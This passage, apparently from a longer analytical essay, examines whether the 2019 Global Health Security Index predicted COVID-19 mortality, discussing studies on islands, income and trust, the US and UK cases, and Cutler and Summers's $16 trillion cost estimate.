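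IHME's approach could be biased the other way. If a model estimated excess deaths in countries without death records partly from the quality of their health care or their level of development, countries with weak health care would get high estimates. These countries usually have low GHS Index scores too, so the score would correlate with the estimated deaths even if it had no relationship with the real ones. Whether this happened depends on which variables IHME used and how much weight they carried in countries without records. The Zambian study can't settle the matter either, because it shows that reported deaths were much too low in Zambia but doesn't measure excess deaths across Africa.

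Countries that register nearly all deaths allow a safer comparison. In the 59 countries that Jang and colleagues studied, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. They measured excess deaths as a percentage of expected deaths, which also adjusts roughly for age, since an older population has more deaths in a normal year. The negative relationship is therefore not just a product of IHME's model. But most of these countries are relatively rich, so the result is weak evidence about the poorest countries, where the models' estimates differ most.

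### Islands

Iceland, Australia and New Zealand were among the four high-income countries with the lowest CMRs in the 2023 analysis. All three are islands, which can keep a virus out more easily than countries with long land borders. Many small island states have low GHS Index scores and also had low mortality, which weakens the overall correlation between higher scores and fewer deaths.

Boyd, Baker and Wilson tested this in a 2025 *BMJ Open* analysis, summarised in a briefing for New Zealand's PHCC. They compared the 2019 scores with age-standardised excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, analysing 47 island jurisdictions separately from 142 others. Excess mortality averaged 59 per 100,000 people in the island jurisdictions and 193 in the others. The scores had no meaningful relationship with mortality among the islands. Among the other jurisdictions, higher scores were associated with lower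 mortality, even after controlling for GDP per head and government corruption.

In the model, the score, income and corruption together accounted for 48% of the variation in mortality among the 128 non-island jurisdictions with full data. Higher scores in every category except compliance with international norms were associated with lower mortality, and the association was again strongest for risk environment.

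For a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, the model implies 26.7 fewer deaths if the score were 10 points higher. A 2024 draft of the study gave 26.75 fewer deaths for an increase of only 5 points. These two figures are not directly comparable because the scores and models differed. The draft used the 2021 scores and a straight-line model, in which a 10-point increase implies the same reduction in deaths in every country. The published analysis used the 2019 scores and the cube root of excess mortality, so the same increase implies a larger reduction where mortality is higher. At the non-island average of 193 deaths per 100,000, the published figures imply about 42 fewer deaths for 10 points, roughly a fifth less than the draft's 53.

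The draft's finding on economic growth did not hold up either. In the draft, growth in non-island countries was about half a percentage point a year higher for each additional 5 points in their score. In the published version, the economic model fitted the data poorly, and Boyd, Baker and Wilson concluded that other factors had driven economic outcomes.

The advantage of islands does not seem to come simply from stricter border rules. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, a 2025 article by Boyd, Baker and others, covers 193 jurisdictions. About four-fifths of them imposed the strictest level of border control at some point, and the proportion was nearly the same for islands as for other countries. But islands had a better chance of making such rules work. The five jurisdictions with an explicit policy of keeping the virus out or eliminating it had slightly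 fewer deaths than normal (−2.1 per 100,000), while the rest had an excess of 166.5 per 100,000. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of the policy from that of geography.

There are two reasons for caution about the non-island result. First, the researchers divided the countries after everyone knew that islands had done well, and a user of the 2019 index had no warning that its scores would be uninformative for a quarter of the world's countries. Second, the mortality figures came from the Global Burden of Disease study, which IHME coordinates. The island analysis is therefore not an independent check on IHME's estimates, though it is still a useful check on the role of geography.

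### National income

Wealth could also explain the association between scores and mortality, since GDP per head predicted mortality about as well as the index in Goldschmidt's European comparison. If wealth fully explains the association, countries with higher scores should have no lower mortality than others of similar income.

Jang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They divided their 59 countries into advanced and emerging economies, using the International Monetary Fund's classification. The advanced economies averaged 57.9 on the 2021 index and the emerging ones 47.4. The relationship between score and excess mortality was clear across all 59 countries in 2020 and 2021, but within each group it was weaker and, in most years, not statistically significant. From 2022 to 2024 it was weak even across all 59 countries.

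After the sample was split, scores in both groups still had a standard deviation of about 9 points, so too little variation is not a good explanation for the weaker relationship. Sample size is a bigger concern, because neither group had enough countries for a modest relationship to show up reliably. Jang and colleagues conclude that the index is better understood as a marker of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of mortality among comparable countries.

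Ledesma and colleagues' 2024 article also divided countries into the World Bank's four income groups. Before vaccines, a 10% higher score was associated with an age-adjusted death rate that was 10% lower in low-income countries, 22% lower in lower-middle-income ones, 9% lower in upper-middle-income ones and 13% lower in high-income ones. None of the four results is statistically significant by itself. All four are in the same direction, which is mild evidence that the index captures something besides wealth, though the death rates again came from IHME.

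Income is also a poor predictor by itself. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* (Schumacher, Kyu and colleagues, 2024) compared excess mortality with an index of social and economic development. More developed countries generally had lower excess mortality, but 26 of 29 countries in central and eastern Europe and central Asia had higher excess mortality than their development would suggest, and 33 of 34 in south-east Asia, east Asia and Oceania had lower.

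Researchers also disagree about how to treat income. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, when discussing the weaknesses of earlier studies, cite a 2024 article by Joseph Dieleman, Erin Hulland, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues titled *Assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures must properly account for national income*. One issue is that an extra $1,000 per head matters much more in a poor country than in a rich one. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, and Ledesma and colleagues in 2024, allowed for this by using the logarithm of GDP, and both groups still found an association.

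Wealth may reduce deaths partly by paying for preparedness. A rich country can afford laboratories and epidemiologists, and if these save lives, controlling for income removes some of the benefit that the researchers are trying to measure. Without that control, the association between the index and deaths also reflects everything else that money buys, including early access to vaccines. Neither estimate therefore isolates the effect of preparedness.

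### A null result from 177 countries

The most extensive study to find no relationship appeared in *The Lancet*. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, analysed 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. Like Ledesma and colleagues, they used IHME's estimates, which correct for under-reporting. Unlike them, they did not use deaths per head as their outcome. They split it into its two components:

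deaths per person = infections per person × deaths per infection

The first component shows how well a country prevented infection, and the second, the infection-fatality ratio, shows how likely an infected person was to die.

The researchers first estimated what each country's figures would have been if its background conditions had matched the world average. For infections, these conditions included the season, altitude, population density and GDP per head. For the infection-fatality ratio, they included age, body weight, smoking, air pollution and GDP per head. The researchers then compared the adjusted figures with 28 characteristics that policy might change, one at a time. These included the 2019 GHS Index, the JEE and their main components. Finally, they examined whether trust and corruption were related to vaccination and to how much people reduced their movements.

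Neither the GHS Index, the JEE nor their components were related to infections or the infection-fatality ratio. The result was similar for the period up to 15 October 2020, before vaccines. Bollyky and colleagues pointed to Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic as countries with low scores that had so far kept both adjusted infections and the adjusted infection-fatality ratio low. They concluded that a high ranking was neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

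However, countries where more people said that most others can be trusted had fewer infections, as did countries with more trust in government and less corruption. If the relationship is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have prevented 40.3% of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 12.9%. Neither kind of trust was related to the infection-fatality ratio. In the richer countries, trust was also associated with higher vaccination rates. These findings depend on opinion surveys that do not cover every country, and the researchers stressed that their study was not designed to establish causes. They also could not explain 60.6% of the variation in infections.

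Several differences in method may explain why Bollyky and colleagues found no association while Ledesma and colleagues found one in data from the same institute. One is the choice of outcomes. Suppose a higher score goes with 5% fewer infections and 5% fewer deaths per infection. Each difference might be too small to detect, but together they would mean almost 10% fewer deaths per head, which is easier to detect.

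The studies also differ in how they adjusted for background conditions. Bollyky and colleagues removed the influence of income and the other conditions from the outcomes but not from the scores. This makes associations look smaller than they are whenever the scores are related to those conditions. If the conditions accounted for half of the variation in scores, the method would on average show only half of the true association. It could also understate the association between the trust measures and infections. The method could therefore make a modest association look like none, but it could not create a false association.

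These explanations don't fully resolve the conflict. In 2024, Ledesma and colleagues also analyzed IHME's estimates of infections and found that a 10% higher score went with 13.5% fewer infections after 100 days and 9.1% fewer after 300 days. They counted days from each country's first reported case and controlled only for income, while Bollyky and colleagues used calendar dates and controlled for several other conditions. The two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same institute's figures, which suggests that the relationship is not very robust.

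The infection estimates are also less certain than the death estimates. IHME derived them from deaths, hospital patients, reported cases and antibody surveys, and used models to fill the gaps. Its estimates range from 1 infection per 1,000 people in China to 988 per 1,000 in Afghanistan.

The sceptics had also taken a position earlier. In 2020, Bollyky and Dieleman co-wrote an article with Sawyer Crosby for Think Global Health that found a mismatch between preparedness scores and deaths. The Gates Foundation helped to fund both the *Lancet* study and the index.

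### What remains of the poor record

The table compares the main results for the overall GHS Index score.

| Study | Outcome | Adjustments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Reported deaths per million, first half of 2020 | None | Higher scores, more deaths (r = +0.31) |
| Bollyky and colleagues | Infections per head and infection-fatality ratio, to September 2021 | Undercounting, age, income, season and other conditions | No relationship |
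| Ledesma and colleagues (2023) | Excess deaths, 2020–2021 | Undercounting, age, income | Fewer deaths with IHME's estimates, no relationship with the WHO's or *The Economist*'s |
| Ledesma and colleagues (2024) | Estimated COVID-19 deaths after 100 and 300 days | Undercounting, age, income | Fewer deaths, clearly at 100 days and borderline at 300 |
| Boyd, Baker and Wilson | Excess deaths, 2020–2021 | Undercounting, age, income, corruption, island status | Fewer deaths outside islands, no relationship on islands |
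| Jang and colleagues | Excess deaths as a share of expected deaths, 2020–2024 | Undercounting, income group | Fewer deaths in 2020–2021 overall, mostly no clear relationship within income groups |

None of the later studies in the table found significantly higher mortality in countries with higher preparedness scores, whichever estimates they used. The earlier claim that better-prepared countries did worse in the pandemic depended on reported deaths, which favour countries that undercount them, and on comparisons that ignored age.

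This does not mean the index had a good record. The evidence that higher scores went with fewer deaths worldwide comes mainly from one institute's estimates, and the relationship disappears when two other sets of estimates are used. Among countries with reliable death records, higher scores did go with fewer deaths in the first two years, but much of that relationship may reflect wealth. The part of the index most consistently associated with fewer deaths was the risk environment category, which had the smallest weight in the 2019 edition and measures things like effective government rather than plans or laboratories. The *Lancet* study found no relationship even for this category.

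The corrections also do little to lessen the index's most conspicuous failure, which was ranking the United States first. After adjusting for undercounting and age, Ledesma and colleagues found that 40 of the 57 high-income countries had lower CMRs than the United States.

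## Why some high-scoring countries did badly

The United States and the United Kingdom ranked first and second in the 2019 index but did badly in the pandemic. Their scores were based on capacities such as laboratories, stockpiles and plans. In 2020, some capacities didn't work as described, so their scores were wrong. Others worked well but governments failed to use them, so their scores were accurate but less informative than they looked. The first problem is a more serious fault in the index than the second.

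### The United States

On 26 February 2020, when the United States had about 60 known cases, President Donald Trump showed reporters a list of the best-prepared countries, which he credited to Johns Hopkins. "We're rated number one for being prepared," he said, according to the White House (2020) transcript. A reporter then asked whether he agreed with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that the virus would inevitably spread in the country. He replied that the United States was "totally prepared" whatever happened, and cited the study as evidence.

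PolitiFact found that Trump had cited the rank accurately, but noted that the same study had found no country fully prepared. He later claimed at a rally that the United States ranked first "by far". Johns Hopkins researchers responded that it was only a few points ahead of other rich countries at about the same level of preparedness, TribLive reported.

The detailed scores also showed weaknesses in the United States, despite its first place overall. It came first in the health system category with 73.8, although this was its own lowest category score. It ranked 175th of 195 countries on access to healthcare, as NTI's *The U.S. and COVID-19* pointed out in April 2020. It also scored 60.4 for the capacity of its clinics and hospitals, and zero for public confidence in government. On the indicators most relevant to COVID-19, it scored 76.8, nearly 7 points below its overall score.

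These low scores gave some warning of what went wrong, but the high ones were misleading because some capacity went unused and some was missing. The United States scored 98.2 for detection and had excellent laboratories, but federal restrictions stopped them from developing their own tests for the virus until 29 February 2020. According to a later account on the GHS Index website, this probably let the virus spread undetected, and the national stockpile of protective equipment had not been sufficiently replenished after the 2009 influenza pandemic.

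The index also measured only national capacities, although state and local governments handle much of the American response to an epidemic. Nuzzo and Ledesma (2023) report in *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly* that spending cuts had eliminated more than 55,000 jobs at local health departments. More than a million Americans died of COVID-19, and life expectancy had its largest two-year fall since 1921–23. Nuzzo and Ledesma call the United States a clear outlier among highly prepared countries, with age-adjusted mortality more than eight times what they would have expected.

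According to NTI's summary of a 2020 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, the index's experts argued that two other countries, South Korea and Thailand, had used comparable capacities far more effectively. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that South Korea had mostly lived up to its ninth-place ranking, testing hundreds of thousands of people for free. Experts there credited the country's experience with the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003.

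Nuzzo and Ledesma also blame politics. Support for the health agencies started high in both American parties and then fell, more steeply among Republicans, and compliance with health advice followed the same pattern. Nuzzo and Ledesma can't tell whether the public lost confidence before or after political leaders lost interest. They call their conclusions only suggestive, because nobody has fully audited how the government made its decisions. They want Congress to order a bipartisan inquiry like the one that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001.

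### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has held such an inquiry, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Heather Hallett. It can compel people to hand over documents and testify under oath. For its first report, on the years before the pandemic, it called 68 witnesses and disclosed more than 18,000 documents to the parties.

In 2019, many people in the UK and abroad believed that the UK was one of the best-prepared countries in the world. Its second place in the index seemed to confirm this belief but can't have created it, since the index came out only in October 2019. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the UK was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency.

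The contrast between score and actual preparedness is sharpest in rapid response, the category that covers plans and exercises. The UK scored 91.9, the highest in the world. Yet Hallett found that the government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, covered only influenza pandemics, and was "virtually abandoned" when COVID-19 arrived. The country had also failed to learn enough from earlier emergency exercises.

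It was reasonable for the UK to plan for an influenza pandemic, which was a serious risk, but it was a mistake to plan for little else. In particular, the UK had no system it could quickly expand for testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating the infected. Coronaviruses had already caused outbreaks in Asia and the Middle East, and Hallett concluded that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable, according to a newspaper report relayed by Patient Safety Learning.

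She also found that the structures for emergency planning were too complicated and that advisers suffered from groupthink. Ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge it enough. Researchers will not discover these problems by checking whether a government has published a plan.

The UK's failure therefore began before anyone had to use the plans, and the response made things worse. In her second report, on decisions during the pandemic, Hallett found that the UK's four governments had often done "too little, too late", as North Edinburgh News' *COVID verdict* reported.

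The index was more accurate about the UK's health system, which scored only 59.8. Hallett found that health and social care had been running close to or beyond capacity even in normal times. She also thought that better preparation might have avoided some of the deaths and financial costs. Her report is evidence that preparedness matters and that the 2019 scores partly mismeasured it.

### The defence of preparedness scores

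Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) give the most direct defence of the scores in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* They accept that the GHS Index, the JEE and the self-assessments that countries send to the WHO failed to predict how countries did, but argue that this is a poor reason to reject them.

They first question the quality of the outcome data. They argue that deaths were undercounted, and that death totals leave out differences between groups within a country and the social and economic disruption that governments were trying to limit.

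Undercounting did bias the comparison against the scores, but correcting that bias does not show that the scores work. The argument that a country's success is too complicated for a single number also counts against giving its preparedness an overall score, since preparedness is probably too complicated for one as well.

Stoto and colleagues also object to cross-sectional studies, which compare different countries instead of following the same countries as their capacities change. These studies usually add up deaths from several waves, although governments faced different variants and used different policies in each. In Goldschmidt's analysis, the European correlations changed sign within a year, which shows how much the choice of date can matter.

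However, they don't apply this objection consistently. They say the GHS Index is a good measure of resilience, by which they mean preparedness plus trust and effective leadership, and they cite the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues as evidence. That study is also cross-sectional and adds up deaths over two years, so if the design is too weak to count against the index, it can't support the index either.

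Stoto and colleagues defend the scores mainly by pointing to their purpose. They think it is reasonable to ask whether a hospital's infection-control score predicts deaths after surgery, because the causes are stable and well understood. In a pandemic, however, the effect of a laboratory or a plan depends on leadership, public trust and many other conditions. The JEE is meant to find gaps and help countries and donors direct money to them, and the WHO self-assessments are meant to hold countries to their obligations under the International Health Regulations. Stoto and colleagues therefore think critics should ask whether the scores find real gaps.

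Finally, they argue that the measured capacities are necessary for a good response but not sufficient. A country needs laboratories to find cases, but they won't help much if the government ignores the results or people refuse to isolate. On this view, a country can score high and still fail, as the United States did.

### What could show a score to be wrong

Even if capacities are necessary but not sufficient for good outcomes, they should still be related to outcomes. Suppose 100 countries face the same epidemic and 50 of them have good laboratories. If good laboratories are necessary but not sufficient for keeping deaths low, perhaps 15 of the 50 countries with them will keep deaths low, and none of the other 50 will. Researchers should be able to detect this difference, unless hardly any country keeps deaths low or the scores don't measure laboratories well.

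Countries that do well without a supposedly necessary capacity are evidence that it isn't necessary. The low-scoring countries that Bollyky and colleagues named are possible examples, although luck, the late arrival of the virus or poor data may explain their results. New Zealand is a better-documented example. It scored below the world average for detection and still kept deaths very low.

New Zealand may also be the best example of using the index as its producers intended. In *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security*, Rose, Paterra and colleagues cite media reports that the country designed its strategy to avoid exposing the weaknesses the index identified in 2019. If those reports are right, knowing about a gap helped even though the government had no time to fill it. That would also mean the missing capacity was not strictly necessary, at least for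 an island country that could close its borders.

The claim that the index finds gaps has to be tested differently, by comparing its scores with what people later discover about the capacities it scored. The results for the United States and Britain are mixed.

| Country | Weakness the scores showed | Weakness the scores missed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Poor access to healthcare, very low public confidence | Depleted stockpile, restrictions on laboratory testing, cuts to local health departments |
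| United Kingdom | Strained health system | Plans for the wrong disease, no test-and-trace system that could expand quickly |

Two countries that attracted attention because they did badly can't show how well the index finds gaps in general. A fairer test, which wouldn't require another pandemic, would be to visit a random sample of countries and check whether the capacities they received points for actually worked. If inspectors regularly found empty warehouses or unusable plans in high-scoring countries, the index would be failing to find gaps, which its defenders say is its job.

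Because the index has repeated editions, researchers could also test whether countries that raised their scores do better in the next epidemic than similar countries that did not. This would partly answer the objection to cross-sectional studies. Jang and colleagues found a weak relationship between scores and mortality within income groups, which is already a reason for doubt. If the relationship stayed weak in larger samples and across several epidemics, it would be hard to maintain that the capacities in the index save many lives, whatever its purpose.

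Rose and colleagues, who include several of the index's producers, compare the index to a fire safety survey. The survey might record whether a building has working alarms and holds evacuation drills, but it can't predict whether the occupants will leave when the alarm sounds. This is a fair reason not to expect an accurate forecast for any one building. But across many similar buildings, we would still expect fewer deaths in those with alarms. If we didn't find fewer, we would want to know whether the alarms worked.

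The defence is also much more convincing for the answers to individual questions than for the overall rank. A health minister looking for gaps needs to know which laboratories or plans are missing, and a rank among 195 countries does not show this. A rank is mainly useful for attracting attention and comparing countries, and people who read that one country is better prepared than another will naturally expect it to cope better.

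The producers of the GHS Index also seem to have expected high-scoring countries to respond well. According to the index website's summary of their 2020 *JAMA* article, the index "did not anticipate" an inadequate response by high-scoring countries like the United States. The producers are not responsible for Trump's claim that the country was totally prepared, which contradicted their main finding. But he read their published table correctly when he said the country ranked first for being prepared, and a later warning against using the scores for prediction does not change what the table encouraged people to believe.

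### How the producers responded

In 2021, Rose and colleagues published a study of what the 2019 edition had left out. They used *The Economist*'s data to calculate excess deaths per 100,000 people at 100, 300, 400 and 500 days after each country's first confirmed case. The analysis covered 128 countries at 100 and 300 days and 117 at 500 days. They combined 12 indicators from the index with variables from outside it, including perceived corruption, social cohesion, polarisation, island status and the share of people over 65.

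Countries with less perceived corruption had fewer excess deaths. Each additional point on the Corruption Perceptions Index, which runs from 0 for highly corrupt to 100 for very clean, was associated with 1.9 fewer deaths per 100,000 after 100 days and 3.7 fewer after 500. Greater social cohesion was also associated with fewer deaths at all four dates. Undercounting is unlikely to explain the corruption result, because less corrupt governments probably register deaths more completely, which would make their figures look worse.

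The evidence on polarisation is weaker. Rose and colleagues describe its relationship with excess deaths as consistent, but the relationship was not statistically significant after 500 days (p = 0.317). It is also unclear what they measured, because they define polarisation as serious disagreement over political issues but cite an index of how equally a society distributes resources.

Better scores on some of the index's indicators went with more deaths. Countries that had exercised their response plans had more excess deaths, significantly so after 100 days, and so did countries with lower political and security risk. Rose and colleagues suggest that the political risk result arises because better-run countries count more deaths, which is plausible. They attribute the exercise result to the scoring, since countries could get only 0, 50 or 100 and 73% got 0. But crude scoring usually makes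 a relationship look weaker and does not by itself reverse it. The exercise result could still be a coincidence, especially since the researchers chose the 12 indicators by repeatedly dropping those least related to deaths, which makes chance findings more likely.

The producers used this study to revise the index. For the 2021 edition, they added variables that had influenced countries' responses to COVID-19, and the risk environment category in that edition includes trust in medical and health advice. They also wrote on the GHS Index website that the index "should not be used as a predictive model", because the effects of an outbreak depend on political decisions, the type of disease and chance.

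The United States still came first in 2021, despite again receiving the lowest possible score for public confidence. Adding questions barely changes a country's overall score if those questions carry little weight. Mahajan (2021), in *Casualties of preparedness*, makes the more basic argument that more indicators would not repair the index, because the idea of security behind it leaves out politics and society.

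The newest version, the Africa Health Security Index, was published in July 2026 and scores 54 African countries on 190 questions. NTI and Brown University's Pandemic Center, which Nuzzo now directs, lead it with Economist Enterprise and the Science for Africa Foundation. GHS Index's *About the AHS Index* (2026) describes it as an adaptation of the global index to African priorities. A group of African experts guided its design, and teams at universities in Johannesburg and Tunis led the data checks. The index keeps the six categories, including risk environment, and still relies on public information.

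The index's stated purpose is to find gaps, track progress and help governments and donors decide where to invest. Some of its results suit that purpose well. *Africa's Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026), a release from Brown University Pandemic Center, reports that African countries averaged 56.5 for their capacity to develop vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures, but only 20.7 for their capacity to deploy them. It also reports that 85% of countries have an agency to approve new countermeasures, while only 22% have public plans for handling surges in supply. These figures bring the index closer to measuring whether countries can use what they have, although a public plan may be as poor as Britain's was.

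The producers still equate scores with preparedness, describing Africa in the launch release as nearly 30% more prepared than five years earlier. The scores rose by about that much, but nobody has shown that a 30% higher score means 30% more protection.

### Trust and accountability

Risk environment was the category most consistently associated with lower mortality in the later studies, and the *Lancet* study linked trust to fewer infections. An index designed to predict deaths would therefore give trust and quality of government much more weight. Stoto and colleagues object that countries can't hold one another accountable for having good leaders or trusting citizens. A government can promise to train epidemiologists, a donor can pay for the training and an outsider can check that it happened, but nobody knows how to do the same for public trust within a few years.

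Giving risk environment more weight would also make the score less responsive to things governments can change. If the producers had doubled the category's weight in the 2019 index from 12.8% to 25.6% and reduced the other weights in proportion, a country that improved its detection score by 20 points would have gained 3.3 points overall instead of 3.8. The United States would still have ranked first, with 82.7 to the UK's 77.4. It scored 78.2 on risk environment despite its zero for public confidence, because the category also covers things like infrastructure.

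The African results show the same difficulty. Average scores rose in every category except risk environment, which outside funding and health ministries can do the least to change. If that category had dominated the overall score, the index would have hidden much of the progress its producers wanted to reward.

It would be better to give governments and donors a list of capacities to build, and to publish a separate risk profile covering trust, corruption, age and geography. Rose and colleagues make a similar suggestion, which is to use characteristics that countries can't easily change to identify which countries most need investment. Low trust would then be a reason to prepare more thoroughly, and excellent laboratories could not offset it as they can in a single score.

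## How Cutler and Summers arrived at $16 trillion

A government deciding how much to spend on preparedness needs to know roughly what a pandemic costs. The Harvard economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers (2020) published a widely quoted estimate for the United States in *JAMA* on 12 October 2020. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* put the cost at just over $16 trillion, assuming that the country would largely contain the virus by autumn 2021. Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, had also helped to write an earlier estimate of expected pandemic losses.

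They explained the calculation in a separate *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”*. The total has four terms.

| Term | Calculation | Cost (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost GDP | Gap between two forecasts, 2020–2030 | $7.592 |
| Premature death | 625,000 deaths × $7 million | $4.375 |
| Long-term health impairment | 3.2 million survivors × 1/3 × 35% of $7 million | $2.572 |
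| Mental health impairment | 79 million adults × $20,000 | $1.581 |
| **Total** | | **$16.121** |

Slightly under half of the total is lost output. The rest is a dollar value for lost life and health. It does not include medical bills, although Harvard Magazine's *Economic damages of pandemic estimated at $16 trillion* described the $2.6 trillion for long-term impairment as "health-care costs".

### Lost output

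The GDP figures come from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic forecasts for Congress. In January 2020, before the pandemic had affected the American economy, the CBO forecast GDP up to 2030. It published a new forecast that July in *An Update to the Economic Outlook* (2020). Cutler and Summers subtracted the July figure from the January figure for each year and added up the differences.

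| Year | January forecast | July forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 19,495 | 17,968 | 1,527 |
| 2021 | 19,874 | 18,679 | 1,195 |
| 2022 | 20,203 | 19,222 | 981 |
| 2023 | 20,523 | 19,631 | 892 |
| 2024 | 20,842 | 20,074 | 768 |
| 2025 | 21,159 | 20,541 | 618 |
| 2026 | 21,495 | 21,024 | 471 |
| 2027 | 21,871 | 21,512 | 359 |
| 2028 | 22,250 | 21,973 | 277 |
| 2029 | 22,638 | 22,382 | 256 |
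| 2030 | 23,030 | 22,783 | 247 |

These figures are in billions of 2012 dollars, and the gaps add up to $7.59 trillion. Almost two-thirds of the loss falls after 2021, because CBO expected the economy to recover slowly even once the virus was under control. CBO assumed that social distancing would gradually end by the third quarter of 2021 and that Congress would provide no significant further emergency funding. Its projection included the effects of the four relief laws of March and April 2020, so the gap is the loss that remained despite them.

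Cutler and Summers attributed the whole gap to the pandemic, but CBO had also changed its forecast for other reasons. Its *Supplemental Material for An Update to the Economic Outlook* (2020) attributes about two-thirds of the cut in the growth of potential output, the most the economy can sustainably produce, to unrelated revisions to population and the labour force. By 2030, forecast GDP was 1.1% lower than in January. If two-thirds of that shortfall was unrelated to the pandemic and built up steadily over the decade, it would account for roughly $0.9 trillion of the $7.6 trillion. On the other hand, CBO left out the effects of lost schooling and work experience on productivity because it had too little information to estimate them.

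The GDP term is also in 2012 dollars, while the other three are in roughly current dollars. CBO's May forecasts, as reprinted by In Business Phoenix, put 2020 GDP at $20.4 trillion in current dollars. Comparing that with the $17.968 trillion in the table above implies that prices had risen by about 13.5% since 2012, so the GDP term is too low by about that much.

Cutler and Summers also added up the yearly losses without discounting them, although economists normally count a dollar of output in 2030 as worth less than a dollar today. The other terms don't need discounting, because the deaths and illnesses fall within about a year and the $7 million already covers all the years a person loses. The next table shows the GDP term in 2020 dollars, discounted at 3% a year, a rate common in American cost-benefit analysis.

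| Version of the GDP term | Lost GDP (trillions) | Total cost (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $7.6 | $16.1 |
| In 2020 dollars, undiscounted | $8.6 | $17.1 |
| In 2012 dollars, discounted | $6.9 | $15.5 |
| In 2020 dollars, discounted | $7.9 | $16.4 |

The two problems nearly cancel out, by luck. Using the gap in nominal GDP, which CBO put at $17.5 trillion, would have been a much bigger mistake, because much of that gap is lower forecast inflation rather than lost production. CBO had made the same point about its May forecast in *Comparison of CBO’s May 2020 Interim Projections of Gross Domestic Product* (2020), a letter to the Senate's Democratic leader.

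### Premature deaths

By 25 September 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had provisionally counted 190,076 COVID-19 deaths. In August, about 5,000 people a week were dying, and each infected person was infecting about one other, which would keep weekly deaths steady. Cutler and Summers assumed 5,000 deaths a week for another year, which added 260,000 deaths for a total of about 450,000. They noted that winter could make the pandemic worse but did not adjust for it.

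Cutler and Summers then added 40% for extra deaths from other causes, such as heart attacks in people who avoided hospitals. A study they cited found 55%, but they used a lower figure to be cautious. Adding 40% to 450,000 gives 630,000 rather than the 625,000 they printed, but the difference is worth only $35 billion.

The $7 million is a value of a statistical life (VSL), the sum people will pay for a small reduction in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided:

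VSL = willingness to pay / reduction in risk

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. Nobody here has priced a particular person's life. Economists infer most VSLs from the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs, and others from surveys.

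American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. Cutler and Summers cited Lisa Robinson's article in The Regulatory Review, *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life*, for this figure. According to the Harvard Gazette's *What might COVID cost the U.S* (2020), they reduced it to $7 million to be more conservative. They did not derive the lower figure from any particular study.

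A common objection is that a VSL describes small risks and can't be scaled up to mass deaths. Econlib's *Valerie Ramey Has the Same Quandary I Do* gives the extreme example of Martians who take all 330 million Americans hostage and demand $10 million for each. The ransom would be $3.3 quadrillion, more than 150 times the country's GDP.

Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of covid-19*, calculated how quickly the problem grows with the size of the risk. He assumed a person with $60,000 of wealth and a VSL of $10 million that falls in proportion to wealth as the person spends. The average amount this person would pay per unit of risk drops to $9.2 million for eliminating a risk of 1 in 1,000, and to $4.9 million for a risk of 1 in 100. The 625,000 deaths in Cutler and Summers's forecast are about 2 in 1,000 Americans, for which Hammitt's formula gives about $8.5 million.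 The objection therefore justifies a value somewhat below $10 million, but it undermines the $7 million figure only for groups at much higher risk, such as the very old.

### Lasting illness and distress

No national figures existed for how many people had survived serious illness from COVID-19, so Cutler and Summers estimated the number from deaths. They used Covasim, a computer model of the epidemic with probabilities of severe disease, critical disease and death for each age group. For people in their fifties these were 8.2%, 0.8% and 0.6%, which means 14 people survive severe or critical disease for each one who dies. For people over 80 the ratio is only 2.1. Multiplying each ratio by the deaths in that age group gave about 1.2 million survivors to date, and scaling this to the forecast number of deaths gave 3.2 million.

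They assumed that a third of these survivors would have long-term complications. In *JAMA* they attributed this share to COVID-19 survivors, but in the appendix to data on SARS. The review they cited dates from April 2020, too early for long-term results on COVID-19. They based the severity of the complications on research on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which reduces quality of life by about 25% to 35% in moderate cases. They took 35% of the full $7 million, or $2.45 million for each affected survivor, which treats the damage as lifelong.

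Cutler and Summers called this extremely conservative because it ignored any shortening of the survivors' lives. They also assumed nobody who stayed out of hospital would have lasting problems. But the 35% they used was the top of their range for moderate lung disease, and using 25% would have reduced the term to about $1.8 trillion.

For mental health, Cutler and Summers compared two surveys, which found symptoms of anxiety or depression in 11.0% of adults in early 2019 and 40.9% in mid-July 2020. Among 263 million adults, that is an increase of about 79 million people. Typical estimates of the loss in quality of life are 40% for depression and 15% for anxiety. Cutler and Summers used 20%, assumed the loss would last one year, and valued a year of good health at $100,000, the low end of the usual range. This gives $20,000 per person.

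Cutler and Summers acknowledged that a weighted average of the two conditions would have been 33%, which would raise the term to $2.6 trillion. The number of people affected is more doubtful. The two percentages come from different surveys, so some of the increase may come from a change in method. People who report symptoms also do not necessarily have a disorder as serious as those the quality-of-life estimates describe.

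### The dispute over age

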